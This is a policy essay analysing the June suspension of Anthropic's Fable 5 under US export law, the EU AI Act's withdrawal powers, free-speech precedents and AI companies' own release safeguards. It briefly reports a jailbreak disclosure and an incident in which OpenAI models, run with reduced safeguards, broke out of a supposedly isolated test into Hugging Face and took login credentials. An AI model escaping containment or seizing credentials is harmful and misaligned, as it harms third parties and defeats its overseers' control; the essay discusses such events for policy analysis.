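Societies adapt to AI best when it improves gradually, according to the *Economist* editorial in Mint. If regulators held back several generations of Mythos-like models, the few people with access would gain great power, and everyone else would face one enormous jump in capability when the restriction ended.

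Whether one big jump is worse than several small ones depends on how damage grows with the size of the jump. Suppose each new generation released on its own causes 1 unit of damage before people adapt, and regulators hold back five generations. If damage rises in proportion to the jump, releasing all five together causes 5 units, the same as releasing them one at a time, only later. If damage rises with the square of the jump, releasing them together causes 25 units. Nobody has measured how damage grows for AI, but it might well rise faster than the jump, since repair teams that can handle one wave of new flaws may not keep up with five at once.

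The jump is also smaller if people prepare for it. Software companies with access to five generations of models could make a great many repairs before the public sees any of those models. The argument is therefore strongest against secrecy and total bans, and much weaker against a staged release that keeps widening.

The argument about sudden jumps is also hard to reconcile with the argument from substitution. If open-weight models catch up within months, regulators can't hold back several generations of capability, because the public will get most of it from someone else. The *Economist* acknowledges this tension and sets aside worries about China when it makes its point about sudden jumps. An opponent of restrictions can argue that people will get around a ban or that a ban will create a dangerous gap in capability, but the more strongly one argument applies, the weaker the other becomes.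 Neither is a strong objection to a pause of a few weeks.

### The price of candour

Officials learn about many weaknesses from the companies themselves. In May, Anthropic admitted that no company had strong enough safeguards for models like Mythos Preview, and at Fable 5's launch it disclosed that British testers had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, Anthropic was under an export control order. Another company that saw this might publish less about its own models' weaknesses.

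The threat of a ban can give a developer a financial reason to hide a weakness it finds in its own model. Suppose a ban would cost the developer $500 million. If it reports the weakness, there is a 20% chance of a ban, so its expected loss is $100 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that someone else exposes the weakness and a ban follows, so its expected loss is $50 million, half as much.

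The government could change this in two ways. It could fine companies that conceal a weakness, but if the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine would have to exceed $500 million. Or it could be more lenient with companies that report one, for example by letting them repair it under supervision, so that the chance of a ban after a report falls below 10%. The second approach costs less, but it only works if companies believe the promise of leniency. A sudden order with no written account of the danger makes such promises harder to believe.

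June was a poor test of this argument, because officials acted on Amazon's warning rather than on Anthropic's disclosures. Later events don't suggest that companies have gone silent. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July. In August, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such warnings can also advertise a model's strength, but admitting to a weak safeguard is much less flattering, so companies are more likely to keep that secret.

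Disclosure may also become less public. Under Anthropic's commitments to the government, officials should hear early about jailbreaks and misuse, while customers and outside researchers might hear only what the company and the government are willing to release.

A company that fears a ban may give fewer outside testers access to its model, or insist on controlling what they publish. Its rivals have a reason to exaggerate any weakness they find. Officials can limit both problems by testing reported weaknesses themselves before they act.

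### What a deployment order does not reach

An order against deployment controls who may use a model, but it doesn't secure the computers that hold it. In July, OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, broke into Hugging Face during a test in an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the models obtained login credentials in the process.

The intrusion involved no customer and no jailbreak, so a ban on public release would not have prevented it. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people running the test, although much of the press described the models as having gone rogue. They argue that the models were told to find a way through a computer system and did so, and that nobody had reliably enforced a limit on where they could go. They conclude that much of the near-term danger comes from how developers contain their models, and that regulators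 concentrate too much on the terms of public release. Meta said in August that its AI had also hacked another company.

Premise 6 has to account for this, because pausing a release may increase testing. If officials demand thorough tests with the safeguards off, developers must run models in their most dangerous state. The tests are still worth doing, but officials should also require developers to disconnect the test systems from the internet and monitor the models.

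A developer's staff can also keep using a model after public access stops. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses. The June order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees but not its American ones. That distinction would make sense as a measure against espionage, but not against accidents, since an American engineer can misconfigure a test as easily as a foreign one.

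A deployment order is even less able to prevent theft. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without the classifiers that check requests on the developer's servers. The weights stay on those servers whether or not customers have access, so switching off a product does little to protect them. A shutdown can hinder distillation, because nobody can collect answers from an offline model. A government worried about copying would still need rules on how developers guard the weights.

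### Countries that depend on American models

The June order worried US allies mainly because it showed that the United States could, without notice or published criteria, withdraw a model their hospitals or security services relied on. The 18 days of lost work were a much smaller concern. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Even under staged release, Washington now partly controls access, since Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of Anthropic's least restricted tier, according to CNA.

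Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though many European countries were American allies. A frontier model is much harder for most countries to replace, because training costs keep rising and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

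Open-weight models are a cheaper way to insure against losing access to American models. The *Economist* advises governments to make sure that businesses can switch to non-American models on non-American data centres, though it considers dependence on the United States far wiser than dependence on China. While Fable 5 was offline in June, GLM-5.2 drew wide praise for matching Claude Opus 4.8 on long tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If repeated US orders push customers towards models like this, more of the world's AI use will move to systems that nobody can monitor or withdraw, and each order will prevent less harm than the one before.

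China may close off this alternative itself. A July column in Business Standard reported that the commerce ministry in Beijing had met major technology companies to consider restrictions on their best models, including export bans. Chinese legal scholars had also discussed a law that could limit frontier systems to domestic release or keep them from the public. The columnist thought the motive might be genuine concern about security, because cheap models had helped China extend its economic power and a ban would give up that advantage.

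If the United States and China both held back their strongest models, attackers would have to wait longer for a substitute, so a pause in either country would protect people for longer. Countries that had adopted Chinese models as insurance against the United States would lose access to future versions. Those countries, and criminals, could still run the weights they had already downloaded.

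## Legal powers to stop a deployment and the limits on them

A restriction that reduces the danger can still treat the developer and its customers unfairly, so premise 6 also requires a fair process. At a minimum, a developer should be able to learn which rule applies and why officials object to its model, respond to the objections, and have someone else review the decision. In June 2026, no American statute provided such a process for frontier models. The Commerce Department instead used export law, which Congress and earlier officials had designed mainly for goods, software and technical knowledge leaving the country.

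### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of items that have both civilian and military uses. BIS, the bureau that Kessler heads, applies the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. To decide whether a company needs a licence, its officials work through three steps:

1. They identify a controlled item, which can be a physical product, software or "technology". Technology means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item, such as the design of a machine that makes chips.
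2. They establish that an export will take place. Sending the item abroad is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.
3. They check whether this export needs a licence. That usually depends on a public list of items and on the destination, but some buyers, such as foreign military intelligence services, trigger a licence requirement for items that are not on the list.

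The deemed-export rule in step 2 exists because people can carry knowledge across a border. Suppose a chip company in California needs a licence to send a design to China. Without the rule, the company could freely show the design to a Chinese engineer visiting its office, who could then rebuild it at home, and the licence requirement would achieve little. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from this rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

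BIS normally changes its requirements by publishing a rule, often after asking for public comment. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The letter takes effect at once, can stay confidential, and doesn't bind competitors that sell similar products. BIS has sent such letters to the chip designer Nvidia about sales to China. A letter makes sense when officials discover that a buyer is a front for a foreign army, because a published rule would warn the buyer. In June, officials used one against a product with hundreds of millions of users, and Anthropic announced the order the same evening.

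### Why lawyers disputed the June order

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence, which Lutnick feared. Both apply only when something the department may control is exported, and the order was weakest on that point.

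The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separated three things that officials might have been trying to control.

| Object of the control | Who would need a licence | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly the developer, for its foreign staff, because the weights stay on its servers | The smallest, because the weights are the technology itself |
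| Dangerous outputs | The developer, when it gives foreign users certain kinds of help | Officials have to name the controlled item that the output helps someone develop or use |
| Any access to the running model | The developer, for every foreign user and every purpose | Officials have to treat a prompt and its answer as an export of the model |

The letter covered all access to the two named models by foreign persons, so it could be justified only under the broadest theory of what counts as an export. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Fable 5 users receive the model's answers but not its weights. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June.

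The government's best reply is that access may give away part of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from the object code to the source, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If laborious copying doesn't count there, it is hard to see why it should count for a model. Even if it did, distillation would be a reason to stop laboratories from sending millions of prompts, a much narrower measure than cutting off users such as a Canadian lawyer who asks for help with a contract.

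Congress also seems to have doubted that the law reached remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The bill shows that the power was not obvious, though the government could argue that legislators sometimes confirm a power an agency already has.

Harvard Law Review raises another possible defence for Anthropic, an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely. To answer the argument about access, the government would have to claim that using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, because otherwise there was no export. But that claim would mean Anthropic had already given the model to a vast public, which supports the exception. Government lawyers could reply that the exception covers only material people may pass on freely, and that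 Anthropic's terms of use restrict its customers. The defence would not help with Mythos 5, because few people had it.

The order was also much broader than the danger Lutnick cited. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement covered foreign persons from every country. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave officials some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. McGuire complained that Canadians had lost access to the models while loopholes let China buy the chips used to make such models.

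Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework plausible on its face. But he thought a ban on all access would depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute. Officials could probably have controlled the weights, and perhaps specific kinds of output, but they seem to have stretched the law by covering every use of both models.

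A court may never rule on whether the department exceeded its powers. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that it had. The department withdrew the controls a week later, and American courts usually decline to rule on a dispute that is over, though they make an exception for short-lived disputes likely to recur between the same parties. Congress has also exempted most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which people normally challenge arbitrary government action. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the export law or violated the Constitution. Anthropic had the most at stake but chose to negotiate, which got its models back sooner than a lawsuit probably would have.

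### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had ordered agencies to design a gentler, voluntary review within 60 days (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before even a staged release to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

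An early draft of Trump's AI executive order would have made the review of frontier models mandatory, and a later draft set the review period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final text states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing such a model.

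That sentence protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what the section itself authorises, and another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers. BIS could therefore impose a licence requirement under export law without contradicting the order. The order also creates no rights that a developer, or anyone else, could enforce in court. McGuire concluded from the Fable 5 shutdown that the voluntary scheme was in practice mandatory.

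Developers can still legally refuse the review, which is a weakness if a reckless one does. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out or the threshold is too narrow, and says 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that storing sensitive details about many models in government systems would give hackers a new target.

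A White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not describe the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed the framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the administration to publish the framework. It had not done so by 10 September, CBS News reported.

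Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to do badly on it. But a small company that hasn't seen the framework can't tell whether its next model will need a review or how long to allow for one, while large companies that have seen it can plan around it.

### GPT-5.6 and what followed

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early trial of voluntary review. On 26 June, the day Commerce let listed organisations return to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it had shown GPT-5.6 to officials and would, at the government's request, release it first to a small group of partners. OpenAI gave the government the partners' names. It called the limited release a short-term step towards wider release within weeks, and the limited release lasted two weeks.

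The slower start for GPT-5.6 was better for users than the June shutdown, because nobody had built their work around the model and then lost it. The government was also asking for less than a halt. But a request leaves a company with less to challenge than an order does. Lutnick's letter at least cited legal provisions that outsiders could examine. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that nobody had defined when the GPT-5.6 review period began, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended. It also found no published criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations with approved access.

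OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government had demonstrated its power over a competitor. The company may well have agreed anyway, since a staged release is a sensible precaution and it had used one before, but the timing makes it difficult to tell whether it cooperated willingly or out of fear.

The measures that followed have the same problem. On 29 September six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomed the accord's flexibility but noted that it does not settle when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. The accord may give the government one new way to intervene, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break public promises.

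On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said nobody knew what authority Clayton would have in the role or whether it would include reviewing advanced models (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). The force began work in mid-October with a 120-day clock and told AI laboratories to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said officials would look for ways to verify companies' safety claims themselves, and pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

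According to the Cato Institute, another vice chair, Emil Michael, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". Cooperation is a different standard from danger, since a company could cooperate fully and still have a dangerous model, or refuse a request because it thinks officials have misread the evidence. Michael's position is defensible if cooperation means giving testers access and repairing serious flaws, but if it means accepting whatever officials ask for, the law places almost no limit on the government's power to use export controls.

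On 4 November Michael promised that within a week or two the task force would set out all the laws that apply to AI laboratories (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). A list could help companies see which powers officials think the government has. It would not create new limits on those powers, and Michael presented it partly as a way to keep Congress from writing a law that could "kill the industry". The next day the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate its cases involving AI and advise on legislation that would avoid burdensome regulation (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

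Some members of Congress want an explicit power. In July, after the intrusion at Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). De Mooy also describes a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require security testing and independent audits of frontier systems.

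### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from very advanced capabilities and could have serious effects across the EU. The effects can be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so the Commission doesn't have to wait for an attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it.

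A case could proceed as follows:

1. A panel of independent scientists alerts the Commission to a specific risk, or the Commission notices one itself.
2. The Commission's AI Office demands documents. If they don't settle the matter, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model and require access to it, including to its source code.
3. The Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers suitable safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
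4. Otherwise, the Commission can ask for compliance with the Act, for measures to reduce the risk, or for the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall.
5. A provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The grounds for a withdrawal are defined less precisely than the procedure. The Commission may demand safeguards when its tests have produced a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Article 93 does not require such a concern for a withdrawal, only that it be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law separately requires official measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal based on weaker evidence than it needs to demand safeguards.

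The Act also applies protections found in the EU's product safety rules. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to appeal. Before acting, they must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case they may act at once, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not have used them against Fable 5 in June. It does not appear to have withdrawn or recalled any model since. Europe's written procedure is the better one, but its speed is untested. A months-long investigation would be little use against a jailbreak that spreads in days, unless the Commission is willing to invoke urgency.

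### The encryption cases and free speech

American officials face a limit they have met before, the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, because it could hide the messages of foreign armies and criminals. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code with a paper about it. Officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the requirement violated the First Amendment.

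In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code partly to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. A requirement to get a licence before publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with great suspicion. The majority objected to this requirement because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought national security required it, the process had no firm overall time limit, and courts could not meaningfully review the decision.

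Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Officials told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export the same code electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, even though code also makes a computer do something. The judges said that national security could still outweigh that protection, but the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them directly.

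Neither case produced a final ruling on the government's power. The California court withdrew its decision so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. The judges in *Junger* sent that case back to a lower court to consider the new rules. Their reasoning binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but not in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

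A court might distinguish a frontier model from Bernstein's program because a programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. The developer of an open-weight model could reply that researchers study published weights and exchange them to communicate their findings. A court might accept this for some researchers and still regard the weights mainly as a machine. The majority in *Bernstein* expressly declined to treat all software as expression.

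When a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer publishes only the model's answers. Those answers are often plainly speech, and American law gives some protection to people who want to receive information. A user who asked Fable 5 about a historical treaty had a better free-speech claim than one who asked it to break into a bank. An order against all access blocks both requests, so it is easier to challenge than an order against finished exploits. Legion argues in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, a category that American sanctions law protects.

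The order's focus on foreigners complicates the free-speech claim. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad have no rights under the Constitution. Foreigners living in the United States generally have free-speech rights. So do the Americans who lost the model because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from other users. The government would say that Anthropic chose to cut off the Americans. Anthropic could answer that it had no other practical way to comply with the order that evening.

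The standard in *Junger* is also relevant to premise 5. A court that followed it would not require proof that a model had already caused a disaster, but it would require more than the fact that nobody could rule one out. This is close to the weak version of the precautionary principle, combined with a requirement for realistic evidence. If officials had shown a judge that Amazon's technique produced exploits that other models could not produce, they could probably have met that standard.

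### The fear of political misuse

Critics of the June order fear that officials will use safety powers to punish companies they dislike. Their main example is the Pentagon's earlier designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which keeps defence contractors from using the company's technology. Anthropic's lawsuit against the designation was still undecided in early July, when Mondaq expected rulings in late summer or autumn.

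When Commerce stopped Fable 5, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated publicly, writing that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Rozenshtein also reported that officials had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Both facts would have alarmed someone who already suspected a campaign against the company.

The available evidence does not prove that the June order had a motive other than security. Hegseth did not run the Commerce Department, and Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic improved its classifier, as one would expect if security was the real concern. Rozenshtein himself thought the order had a stronger legal basis than the supply chain label. But the order's defenders can't rule out another motive either, because the department has not published the evidence that would explain why it singled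 out these two models.

The Cato Institute is as concerned about future presidents as about this one. An official who can remove a model without publishing a reason could do so because its answers seem too left-wing or spread what the government calls misinformation. Cato says the FTC already intends to treat ideological bias in AI models as a possible form of deception. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Cato analyst Juan Londoño warned that giving officials a say over trusted partners could let them use access to punish companies in conflict with the administration.

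The government is a customer as well as a regulator. Three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA, whose director sets the threshold for review, is also a spy agency that can use unknown software flaws to gather intelligence.

### The case for discretion

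Speed is the best argument for leaving officials free to act. A jailbreak posted online can reach thousands of people in an hour, while an agency may need a year to write a rule. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes a quick and sweeping suspension as the conservative choice because it stops the possible export first and leaves the technical argument for later. On this reading, the June order was export control working as intended.

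The other argument is for secrecy, because a full public account of a jailbreak would teach people how to use it, and evidence that a foreign group had gained access might reveal how American spies found out. Fixed rules also become outdated. De Mooy points out that a threshold based on the computing power used in training can miss a smaller model that a developer has improved afterwards. A developer can also plan its training to stay just below the threshold.

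These arguments have limits. The need for speed justifies acting before a hearing, but not going another two weeks without one. The need to keep a jailbreak from the public does not explain why officials could not describe it in writing to Anthropic, which had already seen the demonstration and had to repair the flaw. Thresholds may become outdated, but that is a reason to revise them often.

Leaving decisions to officials' discretion also makes them harder to predict. McGuire recalled that the Biden administration had to keep updating its chip controls and that businesses complained about the unpredictability, but they at least had a published framework. Without one, a hospital or bank deciding whether to rely on an American model has to guess what the government might do.

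### Comparing the proposed limits

Reformers have proposed several limits on the power to stop a deployment. They would have done different amounts of good in June.

| Limit | Effect it could have had in June | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Anthropic would have known before launch what finding could lead to a suspension | Developers may aim just below the line |
| Written reasons | Anthropic could have tested the government's specific claims | Some evidence is secret |
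| Time limits | Officials would have had to justify each extension | Testing may take longer than the limit |
| Court review | A judge could have decided whether export law covered access | Judges are slow and tend to defer on security |
| Equal treatment | Officials would have had to compare Fable 5 with its rivals | Models are hard to compare, and foreign developers are out of reach |

The government can publish a threshold for review without revealing its tests. De Mooy notes that it has for decades published how strong an encryption product or how fast a computer must be to need an export licence, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She proposes the same division for AI, with a public screen to show developers which models need review and classified tests to decide what happens to those models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, its holding category for newly controlled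 items, to publish the technical features that worry the government.

Such a threshold would have helped only partly in June, because Fable 5 would have met any sensible threshold for review and the dispute was over whether one jailbreak was serious enough to justify a recall. Officials would also need a published standard for deciding when a jailbreak justifies a recall, perhaps based on one of the jailbreak severity scales.

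Requiring written reasons is the least burdensome limit and would probably have helped most. Officials could have sent Anthropic two pages naming the outputs that alarmed them and explaining why other models could not produce them. Staff with security clearances could have read anything secret. Officials might have noticed while writing if their reasons were poor. Good reasons would have made it harder for Anthropic to call the affair a misunderstanding.

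De Mooy wants each review to have a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. But a developer could use up the review period by answering testers slowly, so the period should pause while the developer withholds access. Automatic release is riskier for open-weight models because a mistaken release can't be reversed, so it would be safer to require officials to ask a judge for more time in those cases.

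In an emergency, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, usually for no more than another 14. Under a similar rule, officials could have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June as quickly as they did, but they would have had to justify the order again on 26 June, when Fable 5 was still offline and Commerce was letting only Mythos 5 return.

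Court review matters most when the government's legal power is in doubt. A judge could decide whether a prompt from Toronto is an export, which technical testing could not settle, and could examine classified evidence in private, as American judges do in other security cases. Judges are less suited to deciding how dangerous a jailbreak is, and they might simply accept the government's view. De Mooy would add an appeal to another government authority, which could employ people with technical training. The value of that appeal would depend on whether the president could dismiss those people for disagreeing.

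Equal treatment is hardest to ensure with a confidential letter to a single company, because competitors and the public can't see whether officials applied the same standard to everyone. Such a letter could still be useful as a temporary measure. A statute might let BIS restrict one model immediately, but require the agency within a month either to publish a rule covering every model with the same abilities or to lift the restriction. Officials who were unwilling to apply the rule to a company they liked would then have to lift the restriction on the first model.

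## How AI companies and their staff answer

AI companies restricted their own models over unproven dangers before any government did. They also lobby for and against new laws. A law that let officials stop deployments could cost them a great deal of money, so all of them, including Anthropic, have a stake in the debate over such powers.

### Precautions the companies chose themselves

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to develop weapons of mass destruction. In its report on the decision, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on important tests. The company had not determined that Opus 4 needed the stricter tier, but it "could not rule out the need". In its announcement, Anthropic added that adopting the tier early let its staff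 develop and test the protections before they needed them.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of weakening its earlier promises around the same time. Whether or not the accusation is right, Anthropic writes these rules itself and can change them, so outsiders can't rely on them as they could on a law.

OpenAI rates its models for dangerous capabilities, and the two highest ratings are High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model rated High before deploying it. A model rated Critical must also have adequate safeguards during development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High in biology and chemistry, although the company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe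 biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, for its hacking ability. OpenAI released both products with extra safeguards.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face intrusion and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training.

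OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company restricted access to the model's strongest hacking functions and warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Two days later it released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

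OpenAI therefore slowed down when it suspected that Astra was dangerous, and released the model once it was sure of the danger. This makes sense if the safeguards improved enough in between. But the people who judged whether they had were OpenAI's leaders, who had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

### Whether a company can object when the state does the same

A critic could accuse these companies of a double standard. Anthropic restricted Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger, then complained when the government restricted Fable 5 for what looks like the same reason.

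The best reply is that the same uncertainty can justify a mild measure without justifying a severe one. Suppose misuse of a model would cost $20 billion. Stricter safeguards would prevent half of that loss but cost users $10 million by blocking harmless requests, while a shutdown would prevent all of it and cost $500 million. The safeguards are worthwhile if the chance of misuse is above 0.1%. Shutting the model down instead would cost another $490 million to prevent the other half, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above 4.9%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should therefore support the safeguards and oppose the shutdown.

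This reply fits Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, because customers got all three products. It fits Claude Mythos Preview less well, because Anthropic withheld that model from the public. Still, nobody had built their work around it, and selected defenders could use it from the start. The June order, by contrast, took a product away from people already using it, and the Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 as well.

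A company might also reply that it may do as it likes with its own product, whereas the state uses force. This answer is weaker, because releasing the product puts other people at risk, and the developer has no special right to decide how much risk they should bear.

A company that acts when it "cannot rule out" a danger can't insist that officials prove a danger before they act, since it doesn't wait for proof itself. It can still object that a measure is too severe, that officials haven't explained it, or that they have spared a competitor with an equally dangerous model. Most of Anthropic's public complaints in June were of these kinds.

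### Anthropic's proposal for a power to block models

In the same month as President Trump's executive order on frontier models, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a law that would let the government block dangerous deployments. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, he compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which have to pass rigorous tests. He wrote that if a model did not meet high safety standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". He also thought the order should have made testing mandatory.

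Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the company's proposals, and its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the safety rules in detail. The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that earned $100 million and spent $300 million would therefore be exempt, however dangerous its model was. Anthropic accepts that training may become cheaper and that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on what a model can do.

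The rules would cover four risks:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control, when an AI system acts outside its developer's control
- automated research and development that could make the other three risks worse

Anthropic chose these four risks because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier models could plausibly enable it soon. This reasoning is close to premise 1 of the case for precautionary intervention. Developers would have to test for all four risks and publish summaries of the results. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any substantially riskier models that they used only internally. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer would have 15 days to tell the government.

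Within six months of enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models and publish a review that includes whether it agrees with the company's assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators, and that companies may look for the most lenient one. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

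An agency could then act against a developer on any of four grounds:

1. The developer did not complete or publish the required documents or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

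The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

Under these grounds, whether the agency can act depends on why the danger is uncertain. If an evaluator can't tell how dangerous a model is because it had only two days with it, the agency can act on the third ground. If the evaluator still can't tell after months with the model, the agency has no ground to act, because the fourth requires a positive finding of significant risk. An evaluator might call an unresolved danger significant, but the proposal does not require it to. Anthropic therefore accepts premise 5, on acting before proof, mainly where a developer has not allowed proper testing.

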